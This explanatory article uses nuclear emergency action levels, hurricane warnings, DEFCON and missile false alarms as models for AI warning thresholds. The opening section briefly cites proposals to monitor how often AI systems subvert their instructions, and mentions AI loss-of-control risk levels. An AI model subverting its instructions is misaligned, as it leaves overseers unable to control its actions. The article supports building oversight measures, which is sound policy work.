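# Graded alert systems in nuclear, pandemic and financial governance as models for AI warnings

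## What a graded alert system is and how its thresholds are judged

A graded alert system is a set of ordered levels of danger, with rules on what raises or lowers the level, who declares it and what actions follow. Nuclear plants use one for accidents, the World Health Organization uses one for epidemics, and bank supervisors and volcano observatories have their own. These systems are meant to settle such questions in advance, when there is time to think, so that people don't have to argue about them during an emergency.

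Some researchers now want governments to have something similar for AI, because AI systems are doing a growing share of the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that in March 2026 AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development work with no more than broad direction from people, and that by August the share had reached 26%. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite that figure in arguing that years of AI advances might come to take only months. Ordinary policymaking could not keep up, they argue, so they want governments to prepare responses in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking signals such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert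 their instructions. Such signals are mostly not yet linked to action. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of automation, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has proposed a value at which those measures would trigger limits. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has called for such thresholds, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sketches a scale of five warning levels. Other fields have used such scales for decades.

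### The parts of an alert system

Hurricane warnings in the United States illustrate the parts of a graded alert system. The *signal* is the evidence that forecasters monitor, here a storm's position, winds and forecast track. The *threshold* is the value at which the level is meant to change, here sustained winds of 74 miles per hour. The two main *levels* are a hurricane watch, issued when such winds are possible in an area, and a hurricane warning, issued when they are expected. The *declarer*, the body with authority to announce a level, is the National Hurricane Center for storms in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific.

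According to the National Weather Service's *Hurricane and Tropical Storm Watches, Warnings, Advisories and Outlooks*, a hurricane watch goes out 48 hours, and a warning 36 hours, before forecasters expect winds of tropical-storm force, which begin at 39 miles per hour. Both are timed to these weaker winds, which arrive before the hurricane, because preparing may be unsafe once they begin.

A *prescribed response* is an action that a level requires rather than suggests. A hurricane warning prescribes little. It advises residents to finish their preparations, but local officials decide whether to order an evacuation. The last part is the *stand-down*, the lowering of the level once the danger has passed. A storm can remain destructive after it technically stops being a hurricane, so the Weather Service can keep warnings in force for these "post-tropical cyclones", based on conditions on the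 ground rather than the storm's classification.

Severity scales are one of two other products that can be mistaken for alert levels. The National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* rates hurricanes from 1 to 5 by maximum wind speed alone. It leaves out storm surge, flooding from rain and tornadoes, and even a Category 1 storm can bring a deadly surge. The scale wasn't designed for deciding whether to leave home. A similar scale for nuclear events has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* describes this scale as a tool for communicating with the public and warns against using it to trigger emergency response.

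The other is the forecast, such as the National Hurricane Center's outlook, which gives the probability of a tropical cyclone forming over the next two and five days. People who read the outlook still have to decide what a 40% chance calls for, whereas an alert system already includes that decision.

### From fixed rule to free judgment

Alert systems differ in how much judgment they leave to whoever declares the level. At one extreme, the level changes automatically when a measurement reaches a set value, as in Britain's definition of a heatwave. At the other, officials weigh whatever they consider relevant and announce a level. *Guided discretion* falls between the two: a published indicator gives a reference answer, and officials may depart from it if they explain why. Banking regulators use this arrangement for the Basel countercyclical capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that banks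 build up in good times.

British weather warnings moved along this range in 2011. Before then, they were based on thresholds for the weather itself. Now, according to the Met Office's *How are weather warnings categorised?*, forecasters choose yellow, amber or red by combining the harm they expect with its likelihood. This lets them allow for the same rain doing more damage in some places than in others, but it also makes the colours harder to interpret. According to the Met Office's *Weather warnings guide*, a yellow warning may mean that moderate disruption is very likely, or that something much worse is possible but unlikely, and people have to open the warning to find out which.

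Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, describe a warning system that combined a fixed rule with human judgment. A computer tool counted how many of a set of weather forecasts predicted each degree of severity, then used a matrix to assign a warning colour. Human forecasters took this "first guess" and decided the actual warning. The researchers object that nobody had derived the matrix from stated losses for false alarms and missed storms, so nobody could tell whether it was a good one. In their view, an agency's warnings are hard to defend if it cannot put numbers on those losses and show them to outsiders.

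Outsiders can check a fixed rule, and nobody can talk the declarer out of following it when the time comes. But it can fail in cases its designers did not foresee. Judgment can handle those cases, but when a declaration comes late, observers will struggle to tell whether the declarer honestly misread the situation or lost their nerve. Economou and colleagues want the computed level to serve as an explicit starting point, which a forecaster may overrule for reasons the model left out.

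### When an alarm is worth raising

There is a standard way of making it explicit, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work by Ångström in 1922. Suppose that acting on an alarm costs C, and that acting prevents a loss B if the danger turns out to be real. Anyone who acts pays C for certain. Anyone who waits faces an expected loss of p × B, where p is the probability that the danger is real. Acting is cheaper when p × B is greater than C, that is, when

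p > C/B.

If evacuating a stretch of coast costs $20 million and would prevent $400 million of harm in a hurricane strike, C/B is 20/400, or 5%. At a 10% chance of a strike, the expected loss from waiting is $40 million, which is more than the cost of evacuating, so officials should evacuate. They should hold off at a 2% chance, when the expected loss is only $8 million.

If officials evacuate whenever the probability of a hurricane strike reaches 5%, 19 in 20 of the evacuations they order right at that threshold will be for hurricanes that go elsewhere. On this account, none of those 19 evacuations is a mistake. A sensible system accepts regular false alarms, and their number alone cannot show that its threshold is too low. The less burdensome the precaution, the more false alarms the system should tolerate.

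The rule assumes that people respond to each alarm as they did to the last. Roulston and Smith (2004) modelled users who heed fewer warnings as false alarms accumulate, and found that the best threshold can then be higher than C/B. How much false alarms erode trust in practice is an empirical question.

### Rare dangers

Intuition is a poor guide to the probability p when a danger is rare. Even a detector that seems good can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a danger occurs in 1% of years, and a detector catches 90% of real cases but sounds falsely in 5% of quiet years. Over 10,000 years, it would catch 90 of the 100 dangerous years and sound falsely in 495 of the 9,900 quiet ones. Of its 585 alarms, 90 would be real, or about 15%.

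The detector is still useful, because an alarm raises the probability of danger from 1% to about 15% and silence lowers it to about 0.1%. An alarm therefore justifies action at the coast's C/B ratio of 5%, but not at a ratio of 20%. The detector's value falls quickly as the danger becomes rarer. If the danger came once in a thousand years and the detector were just as accurate, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real, too few to justify acting on them even on the coast.

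Most detectors give a reading on a scale, and someone must choose the threshold at which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous cases but raises more false alarms. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, illustrates this trade-off with a curve along which the odds of an alarm in a dangerous case stay a fixed multiple of the odds of an alarm in a quiet one. For the detector above, that multiple is 171 (odds of 9 to 1 against odds of 1 to 19). The results below cover 10,000 years and change only the threshold, keeping the multiple fixed. They show the coast's costs if each evacuation costs $20 million and if each costs $80 million.

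| Threshold | Dangers caught | Missed alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Total cost, C/B = 5% | Total cost, C/B = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (sounds in 1% of quiet years) | 63 | 37 | 99 | 39% | $18.0 billion | $27.8 billion |
| Middle (5%) | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% | $15.7 billion | $50.8 billion |
| Low (20%) | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 5% | $42.4 billion | $167.0 billion |
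| No alarms at all | 0 | 100 | 0 | none | $40.0 billion | $40.0 billion |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low catches eight more dangers but adds almost 1,500 false alarms, which leaves the coast slightly worse off than with no detector. If evacuating cost four times as much, the high threshold would be the best of the three, even though it misses more than a third of real dangers. No threshold is right for everyone, and only a better detector reduces missed dangers and false alarms at the same time.

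These totals are long-run averages, and a government may reasonably care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about the average. In Stephenson's example, a hazard strikes one day in 30, and guarding against it costs a tenth as much as suffering it. The average monthly loss is smallest when the system gives false alarms on 8% of the days without the hazard. Minimizing the loss in the worst 1% of months raises that figure to 23%. Wanting to avoid catastrophe is therefore a reasonable argument for a low threshold, provided whoever makes it acknowledges the extra false alarms.

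### Why several levels help

An alarm that is either on or off has a single threshold for both cheap precautions, which people should take early, and expensive ones, which should wait for firmer evidence. An alarm with several levels can have a separate threshold for each kind of precaution.

Economou and colleagues give illustrative figures for a member of the public, with the damage from the worst storm set at 100 for somebody who takes no precautions. Acting on a yellow warning costs 4 and cuts that damage to 48. Amber costs 12 and cuts it to 22. Red costs 25 and prevents the damage entirely. For simplicity, the calculations here assume that either the worst storm comes or nothing much does. If red were the only warning available, its threshold would be C/B, or 25%, so at a 20% chance of the storm people would do nothing and have an expected loss of 20. Acting on a yellow warning would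 reduce that to 13.6, which is the cost of 4 plus a 20% chance of losing 48. With all three levels available, expected loss is lowest if people move to yellow at a probability of about 8%, to amber at about 31% and to red at about 59%. The first warning then comes much earlier than the single alarm would have, a false one costs 4 instead of 25, and people take the most expensive precautions only when the storm is more likely than not.

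That result depends on the declarer wanting what the public wants. Economou and colleagues also drew up a table of losses for a forecaster, measured by the embarrassment that mistakes cause. A red warning followed by fine weather counts as a loss of 70 for this forecaster, against 25 for the public. They then worked out the best warnings for each party from the same rainfall records for the English county of Devon. The best policy for the public was to issue a red warning for the three heaviest of eight grades of forecast rain, while the best policy for the forecaster was never to issue one. The Met Office's first-guess tool was closer to the forecaster's policy, and produced one red warning in the winter of 2013–14.

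## Emergency action levels at nuclear power plants

The alert system at American nuclear plants dates from the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a campaign group's reprint of the presidential commission's account, puts the start at 36 seconds after 4 a.m., when pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. Over 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the operators misread the situation. A supervisor declared a site emergency at 6:56 a.m., nearly three hours after the pumps stopped, and a general emergency soon followed.

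The plant therefore had named levels of emergency before the accident, but few people outside it knew what those levels called for. *Wednesday, March 28*, an online history of the accident, reports that police in nearby Harrisburg were unsure what a general emergency meant. The regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, heard about the emergency only at 7:45. The borough of Royalton, less than three miles away, never received official notice. *Royalton Never Got the Word* (Harwood, 1979) reported that the mayor found out after 11 a.m. from a borough employee and a journalist, three hours after the county had cancelled an evacuation alert. Investigators found that no community within five miles had an emergency plan, and that the county plans did not cover evacuation in detail.

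In 1980, the NRC issued new emergency rules, mainly section 50.47 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations and Appendix E to Part 50 of the same title. Under these rules, summarized in the NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025), a new plant cannot get an operating licence unless the commission finds "reasonable assurance" that adequate measures can and will be taken to protect people in a radiological emergency. The applicant must meet 16 planning standards, which include having a standard set of emergency classes and action levels and a way to warn people nearby early. The action levels must be based on conditions and instruments inside the plant as well as on radiation monitoring, so that staff can declare an emergency before any radioactive material has escaped.

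### The four classes

Each of the four classes brings in more people than the one below it. The table combines the definitions in the NRC's *Emergency Classification* with each party's main duties.

| Class | State of the plant | Forecast dose at the site boundary | What the plant does | What state and county do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety may be slipping | No threshold | Notifies authorities and readies its staff | Stand by, and send fire or police help on request |
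| Alert | Substantial loss of safety, actual or possible | 10 millirem | Staffs its technical and repair centres | Put key staff and emergency centres on standby |
| Site Area Emergency | Major failure, actual or likely, of functions that protect the public | 100 millirem | Staffs all its response centres and sends out radiation monitoring teams | Open emergency centres, inform the public, position evacuation staff |
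| General Emergency | Severe core damage, actual or imminent, and containment may fail | 1,000 millirem | Recommends how to protect the public and monitors doses continuously | Decide whether people shelter or evacuate, and carry it out |

A plant can enter any of the upper three emergency classes on a forecast dose alone, and the threshold rises tenfold from each class to the next. The highest threshold, 1,000 millirem, is the dose at which the Environmental Protection Agency begins to recommend protective action. The average American receives about 620 millirem a year from all sources.

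These classes prescribe much more than a hurricane warning does, but mainly for organizations. Lochbaum (2015), in *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains that emergency plans assume an evacuation of everyone within two miles of the plant and up to five miles directly downwind. But the company and the NRC can only recommend an evacuation, and state and local officials decide whether to carry it out.

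### How to write an action level

An emergency action level (EAL) is a predetermined, site-specific, observable condition that places a plant in one of the emergency classes. Most plants write their EALs from NEI 99-01, guidance published by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The sixth edition, *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), groups EALs into recognition categories, such as abnormal radiation (A), system malfunction (S) and hazards (H). Each category contains initiating conditions, which describe events serious enough for a particular class. An EAL gives staff in the control room a specific way to check for such an event, often an instrument reading. Each plant fills in its own instruments and values and specifies the operating modes in which each EAL applies, because a reading that matters at full power may mean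 little when the reactor is open for refuelling.

The initiating condition AA1, for example, belongs to category A and the Alert class. It covers a release of radioactive material that could give somebody at the site boundary a dose of 10 millirem. One of its EALs is met when any of several radiation monitors reads above a set value for 15 minutes or longer. Engineers calculate that value beforehand by working backwards from the dose, assuming a certain release and certain weather.

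The NRC's staff had to ask NEI to restore precalculated readings to a draft of the seventh edition. NEI replied that the commission accepts neither over-classification nor under-classification, and that the readings rest on assumed releases and weather. The wind on the day may be quite different. The published version, which NEI (2024) summarizes, keeps the readings, but plant staff should not use them once they have a dose estimate based on actual conditions. That seems a sensible compromise, since a rough reading is available immediately and a better estimate may take time.

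The guidance leaves more room to declare an emergency than to withhold a declaration. The Emergency Director can declare any emergency class when "other conditions" warrant it, even if no instrument has crossed a threshold. But once staff have confirmed that the plant meets an EAL, they may not decide against a declaration. Officials who use guided discretion, by contrast, can depart from the indicator in either direction.

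### Losing power

Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, and most plants need electric pumps to remove it. Plants normally draw power from the grid and have at least two backup sources on site, usually diesel generators. The following example uses NEI's thresholds and invented times.

1. At 2:00 a.m. a storm cuts the plant off from the grid and both diesel generators start. By 2:15 the outage has lasted 15 minutes, which makes it an Unusual Event.
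2. At 2:40 one generator fails. The plant is now a single failure away from having no alternating current for its safety systems. If that is still so at 2:55, the class rises to Alert.
3. At 3:30 the other generator fails. After 15 minutes without any alternating current, at 3:45, the plant is in a Site Area Emergency.
4. The last step depends on the edition. Under the 2012 text, staff declare a General Emergency if they think they are unlikely to restore power within the time the plant can cope without it, say four hours, or if instruments show that cooling of the core is inadequate. Under the 2024 text, only the second condition counts. In both editions, losing the batteries as well for 15 minutes also makes it a General Emergency.

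The 15-minute waits keep momentary interruptions from raising the class. Dropping the estimate of when power will return from the last step is more debatable. In 2012 NEI stressed timing because an early declaration gives state and local officials as long as possible to protect people. It removed the estimate in 2024 on the grounds that federal rules now require plants to have equipment for handling a prolonged blackout. Staff no longer have to make this prediction, but in some blackouts they will declare a General Emergency later, when the core is closer to damage.

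### Counting barriers

Three barriers hold in the radioactive material: the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed pipes and vessels that carry cooling water, and the containment building. NEI lists readings that indicate the "loss" or "potential loss" of each barrier. Staff check all three against this list and count how many are lost or potentially lost.

| State of the barriers | Class |
|---|---|
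| Cladding or cooling system lost or potentially lost | Alert |
| Any two barriers lost or potentially lost | Site Area Emergency |
| Any two lost, and the third lost or potentially lost | General Emergency |

Suppose a large cooling pipe breaks. The plant has lost its cooling system as a barrier, so staff declare an Alert. If the water level then drops so far that the cladding overheats and bursts, two barriers are lost and staff declare a Site Area Emergency. If pressure inside the containment building then approaches its design limit, the third barrier is potentially lost, and staff declare a General Emergency even though the building hasn't leaked.

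The table has no entry for a problem with the containment building alone. Such a problem counted as an Unusual Event until 2012, when NEI removed that entry in the sixth edition. But an intact building does not rule out a General Emergency after severe core damage, because NEI judged that how containment fails in such accidents is too uncertain to rely on a prediction that it will hold.

Outside this table, conditions don't usually add up to a higher class, so two Alert conditions still make an Alert. The most serious condition decides the class. In Lochbaum's example, a plant that meets four conditions for an Unusual Event and one for a Site Area Emergency is in a Site Area Emergency.

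This makes sense because each class is in effect a list of preparations. If one failure is bad enough to require monitoring teams, the teams are needed however well everything else is working, and an average would make that failure look less serious. Operators would also need a formula for weighing, say, a fire against a falling water level, and would have to apply it under pressure. The drawback of classifying by the worst single failure is that several moderate failures may be more dangerous together than any of them is alone. The Emergency Director can use the power to declare on judgment in such cases.

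### Two limits of 15 minutes

Once indications that the plant has met an EAL reach the control room, staff have 15 minutes to assess the situation and declare an emergency. They then have another 15 minutes to notify state and local governments, so officials should hear within half an hour. If an EAL has its own 15-minute wait, as in the power example, the assessment runs at the same time. Appendix E also bars plants from using the first 15 minutes as a grace period to fix the problem and avoid declaring an emergency.

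A threshold helps little if staff cannot check it in time. In 2024 the Nuclear Energy Institute deleted an emergency action level that relied on analysing samples of contaminated water, because collecting the samples and testing them in a laboratory could take hours. It also removed three events from the conditions for an Alert, partly because staff would often have had to search computer logs to find out when they began.

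The time limits also explain why the plant's own shift staff declare the emergency, since they are there day and night and see the instruments first. *Emergency Classification and Actions*, a procedure from the Palisades Nuclear Plant in Michigan, makes the shift supervisor the Site Emergency Director until someone else takes over. According to Lochbaum, the emergency plan at the Hatch plant in Georgia requires 26 people on shift and allows an hour for 17 more to arrive. The declaration is due long before that hour is up.

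In Japan, the prime minister, far from the control room, decided whether to declare a nuclear emergency. On March 11, 2011, after a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, its operator told the government at 4:45 p.m. that emergency cooling had failed at two reactors. The prime minister declared an emergency at 7:03 p.m., more than two hours later.

### Checks on the operator

Leaving the declaration to the operator creates a conflict of interest. Declaring an emergency brings bad publicity and regulatory scrutiny, so a company has reasons to hesitate, much like the forecaster in Economou and colleagues' model who never issued a red warning. The precise thresholds are the first safeguard, because plant computers record when a reading crosses one and the NRC can compare that time with the time of the declaration.

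The NRC also stations resident inspectors at every plant, with unfettered access according to an industry fact sheet, NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*. Their presence makes it harder to conceal a condition that calls for an emergency declaration, though they don't make the declaration themselves. Every two years each plant takes part in a full-scale exercise, in which NRC inspectors watch the plant's staff and the Federal Emergency Management Agency grades the state and local response. Plants run further drills in the years between.

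The results feed into a performance indicator, the percentage of classifications, notifications and recommendations for protecting the public that staff got right and on time in drills and real events over the previous two years. If a plant falls below 90%, the NRC can step up its inspections. Real emergencies are rare, so the indicator mostly reflects how staff perform in drills, when nobody stands to lose anything by declaring an emergency.

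Lochbaum also points out that the exercises test everyone except the public, who must hear the sirens and know what to do without practice. He wants some exercises in which the NRC and the state disagree. Governments disagreed during the Fukushima accident, when the United States advised its citizens within 50 miles to leave while Japan was evacuating a much smaller area.

### How often plants declare

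Lochbaum counted 29 Unusual Events and three Alerts at American plants in 2013, and nothing higher. With about 100 reactors operating, that is roughly one Unusual Event per reactor every three and a half years. When he wrote in 2015, the last Site Area Emergency had been nine years earlier. According to NEI's fact sheet, there has been no General Emergency since the classes were introduced after Three Mile Island. Plants therefore use the lower levels regularly but have declared the top level, which matters most, only in exercises.

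The LaSalle plant in Illinois declared a Site Area Emergency on February 20, 2006. The reactor had shut down automatically, but workers could not at first verify that three control rods were fully inserted into the core. The declaration was reasonable because nobody could yet be sure that the reactor had shut down fully, although it looks like a false alarm in hindsight.

Some failures have occurred after a plant declared an emergency. On February 7, 1993, an intruder drove through a gate at Three Mile Island and into a turbine building. The plant declared a Site Area Emergency, but the NRC later cited it for a delay in calling out its emergency staff, according to TMIA's *Chronology of Emergency Preparedness Problems at Three Mile Island*. The same chronology describes an Unusual Event there in May 1987, when the plant lost 23 dedicated emergency telephone lines, its commercial lines and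 its link to the NRC. A loss of communications is a reason to declare an emergency, but it also makes it harder for a plant to notify others.

Plants can retract a declaration if a later review shows that conditions never met the EAL. If a plant discovers after the danger has passed that it should have declared an emergency, it reports the lapse to the NRC but does not declare one retrospectively. Counts of declarations therefore leave out some missed alarms.

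### The international scale at Fukushima

The ratings most people heard during the Fukushima accident came from INES, the seven-level severity scale for nuclear events. Japan's regulator provisionally rated the accident 4 on March 12, 2011, and 5 on March 18, the same level as Three Mile Island. On April 12 it raised the rating to 7, the maximum.

The last change reflected new estimates of how much radioactive material had escaped, most of it in March, and not a sudden deterioration at the plant. Anyone who took the scale for an alert system could easily have misread it. On the evening of March 11, the government had already ordered people within three kilometres to leave. It extended the order to ten and then 20 kilometres on March 12, a month before the rating reached 7.

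An INES rating can wait for a good estimate of the release because raising it doesn't require anyone to act and nobody's safety depends on it. Operators have to apply an EAL using whatever information the control room has at the time. When an American plant moves from a Site Area Emergency to a General Emergency, it must recommend protective action.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the NRC endorsed the seventh edition of NEI 99-01, which makes low-level declarations rarer. NEI deleted at least seven of the conditions for an Unusual Event, including a 15-minute leak from the reactor's cooling system and a 15-minute unplanned loss of control-room indications. It also moved some conditions down from Alert to Unusual Event. In one of these, neither automatic systems nor operators at the control consoles can shut down the reactor, but the failure has not yet endangered cooling.

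NEI argues that plants can handle such events with their ordinary procedures and staff. The opposing argument is that an Unusual Event is meant to prepare people for something worse, and that a low threshold is justified when precautions take few resources. Deciding between these arguments requires figures on how often these events lead to something serious and what resources each declaration takes. The wording of the new edition may also need more work, since by June 2026 NEI had submitted a query about a condition for a Site Area Emergency at one type of reactor (NRC, *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question*, 2026).

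The NRC describes the purpose of its emergency rules as reducing radiation doses in accidents that could expose people beyond federal guidelines. Critics petitioned it to make sure that protective actions do more good than harm overall, since long evacuations can also damage health. The commission agreed in July 2025 to consider those effects when it revises its rules, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* (2025). In terms of the cost-loss rule, the petitioners say that the NRC has set the cost of acting too low. If they are right, a General Emergency should lead to evacuation less readily than it does now.

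The largest proposed change concerns who must prepare. Large plants plan for shelter or evacuation within about ten miles. The NRC's *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors and other new technologies* (2023) created an alternative for small and novel designs, with planning zones that depend on the reactor's hazard and may end at the site boundary. On July 1, 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed allowing more flexible zones and extending performance-based emergency planning, which sets results to achieve rather than detailed requirements, to every type of reactor. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the wider package of reforms would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Smaller zones could save money on precautions that a safer reactor may not need. But if an accident spread further than the designers expected, the plant's declaration would reach communities that had not planned for it, as happened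 at Three Mile Island in 1979.

The proposal carries out a 2025 executive order that gave the NRC until November 23, 2026, to overhaul its rules. At a public meeting in March 2026, officials said they were on target to meet that deadline, according to *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (Nuclear News, 2026). The emergency planning changes were still pending in late October, when the NRC finalized its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that this rule lets companies seeking reactor licences reuse test data from government demonstration programmes.

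## DEFCON, missile-warning false alarms and terrorism colour codes

The United States military has five defense readiness conditions, or DEFCONs, which describe how prepared its forces are to fight. They run from DEFCON 5 in ordinary peacetime to DEFCON 1 when war is imminent. Unlike the emergency classes at nuclear plants, the levels have no published thresholds, and the military does not announce changes to the public.

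The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, set up DEFCON in 1959. Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* traces it to communication mix-ups during an air-defence exercise with Canada. The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) quotes the Joint Chiefs' reasons. They wanted to get clear orders to their commands in time and to see quickly how ready each command was.

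| Level | Meaning | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Normal readiness | Ordinary peacetime |
| DEFCON 4 | Closer intelligence watch | Strategic Air Command for much of the Cold War |
| DEFCON 3 | Higher readiness | Worldwide in 1960, 1962, 1973 and 2001 |
| DEFCON 2 | One step short of general war | Strategic Air Command in 1962, some forces in the 1991 Gulf War |
| DEFCON 1 | Maximum readiness | None known |

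The president and the secretary of defense control the DEFCON level, usually acting through the Joint Chiefs, though commanders can also raise it for their own units. Different commands can therefore be at different levels. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the demilitarized zone, US forces in Korea went to DEFCON 3 while the rest of the military did not. Smithsonian magazine counts at least a dozen such limited alerts since 1959.

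Each command has already written plans for each DEFCON level, so a change of level sets off many specific actions. When the order for DEFCON 3 reached the missile crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana in October 1973, officers checked that the blast doors were shut, took their launch keys and code cards out of the safes and laid them on the console. On Guam, crews prepared extra B-52 bombers. At a base in New Hampshire, two-man bomber crews had to guard their secret war orders, each man keeping the other in sight, until their aircraft was formally on alert. An alert can also exhaust the crews it is meant to prepare. One pilot recalled having had less than two hours' sleep in 36 hours, with a difficult flight possibly ahead of him.

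Ready-made plans also fit badly when the danger is new. On September 11, 2001, officials chose DEFCON 3 as the quickest way to secure the perimeters of military bases. The same order put bomber and missile bases on short-notice alert, which did not help against hijacked airliners.

### A raised level as a message

A military alert can change the threat it responds to, unlike a hurricane warning, because a rival government can see forces getting ready and respond. American leaders have often raised readiness to prompt such a response.

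On October 22, 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, where the Soviet Union had secretly placed nuclear missiles. US forces went to DEFCON 3, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, went on to DEFCON 2. *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* (Burr and Kimball, 2022) reports that the Soviet Union also raised its alert level, though not as high. Forces on both sides stayed on alert for about 30 days, some three weeks beyond the settlement of October 28. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), a collection of declassified documents, notes that American warning systems also produced false warnings during the crisis. Such errors were more dangerous while both sides' forces were at high readiness.

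The 1973 alert was mainly a signal to Moscow. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on October 6, and by October 24 Israeli forces had trapped an Egyptian army. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote that Moscow might send troops on its own to enforce a ceasefire, and US intelligence reported that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. Late that night, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and a small group of officials ordered DEFCON 3 worldwide. In his memoirs, quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014), President Richard Nixon wrote that he wanted action, "even the shock of a military alert". Burr and Kimball write that Nixon took no part in the decision because he was drunk. The worldwide alert ended on October 26, but the fleet in the Mediterranean did not stand down until mid-November.

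The Soviet leadership was disconcerted by the 1973 alert but did not respond with one of its own. It also sent no troops, so the alert may have worked. Burr and Kimball, however, consider Brezhnev's threat a bluff and the alert an overreaction, in which case the troops were never coming. Alerts meant to deter are hard to evaluate afterwards, because the threatened action does not happen whether the alert succeeded or was a false alarm.

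An alert meant as a signal can also fail to influence its audience. In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the readiness of nuclear forces, hoping to worry Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for concessions. The Soviet Union did not apply that pressure. Burr and Kimball suggest that Soviet leaders may have found the alert pointless or unbelievable because there was no crisis between the United States and the Soviet Union at the time.

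The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) describes how, in November 1983, a Soviet air army responded to a NATO nuclear exercise with an alert that included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons. The American general Leonard Perroots saw the reports but decided not to raise US readiness in response. He later asked what might have happened if he had. If both sides had followed a rule of matching the other's alert level, each step up would have justified the next.

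### How officers judge a missile warning

DEFCON levels usually change in response to political events that unfold over hours or days, but a missile launched from the Soviet Union would have reached the United States in about 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine could have arrived sooner. Officers therefore had a separate procedure for deciding whether a missile warning was real.

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, analysed the sensor data and passed its results to SAC, the Pentagon's command centre and a backup centre. If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts began a conference. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate report, describes three kinds of conference and counts those held between January 1979 and June 1980.

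| Conference | Who takes part and why | Number in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers check harmless events and changes to the sensors | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers evaluate a detection that might threaten North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers join, and forces take first steps to survive an attack | 4 |
| Missile attack | The president and all senior officials join | 0 |

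The first conferences were frequent because the satellites detected launches by the heat of rocket motors, and other things on the ground and in the atmosphere give off similar heat. Engineers could have made the satellites less sensitive, but then they might have missed a launch. The conferences let NORAD set a low threshold for examining a signal and a much higher one for alerting the president.

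Officers checked satellite detections of a missile's heat against radar, which tracks the missile itself. Something that causes a false reading in one sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other at the same time. But radar detects a missile later, so waiting for it leaves less time to respond.

Only two of the four threat assessments began with real objects in the sky. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling piece of rocket for a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980 Soviet submarines fired four missiles in training, and the projected path of one included part of North America.

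### November 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at all four command posts showed a mass Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to a National Security Archive headline. The data came from a simulated attack that had somehow entered NORAD's live computer system.

Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command forces in a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers there and at SAC had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. The conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Jimmy Carter, attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

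Accounts differ on how far nuclear forces reacted. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the alarm and had the military's records, so his account is stronger, though he had a reason to reassure the president.

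Soviet leaders learned of the alarm from newspapers. Brezhnev wrote to Carter on November 14 that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time especially worried him. The cause is less certain than press accounts suggested. They said someone had loaded the wrong tape, but after months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. NORAD then built a separate site for testing, which cost $16 million and began operating in September 1980.

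### June 1980

The next false alarms came before the test site was ready, this time because of a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other posts to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Early on June 3, SAC's screen showed two missiles coming from submarines, and the number soon jumped to 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Then SAC's screen showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's began to show an attack as well. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), one display showed 220 missiles as having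 already landed.

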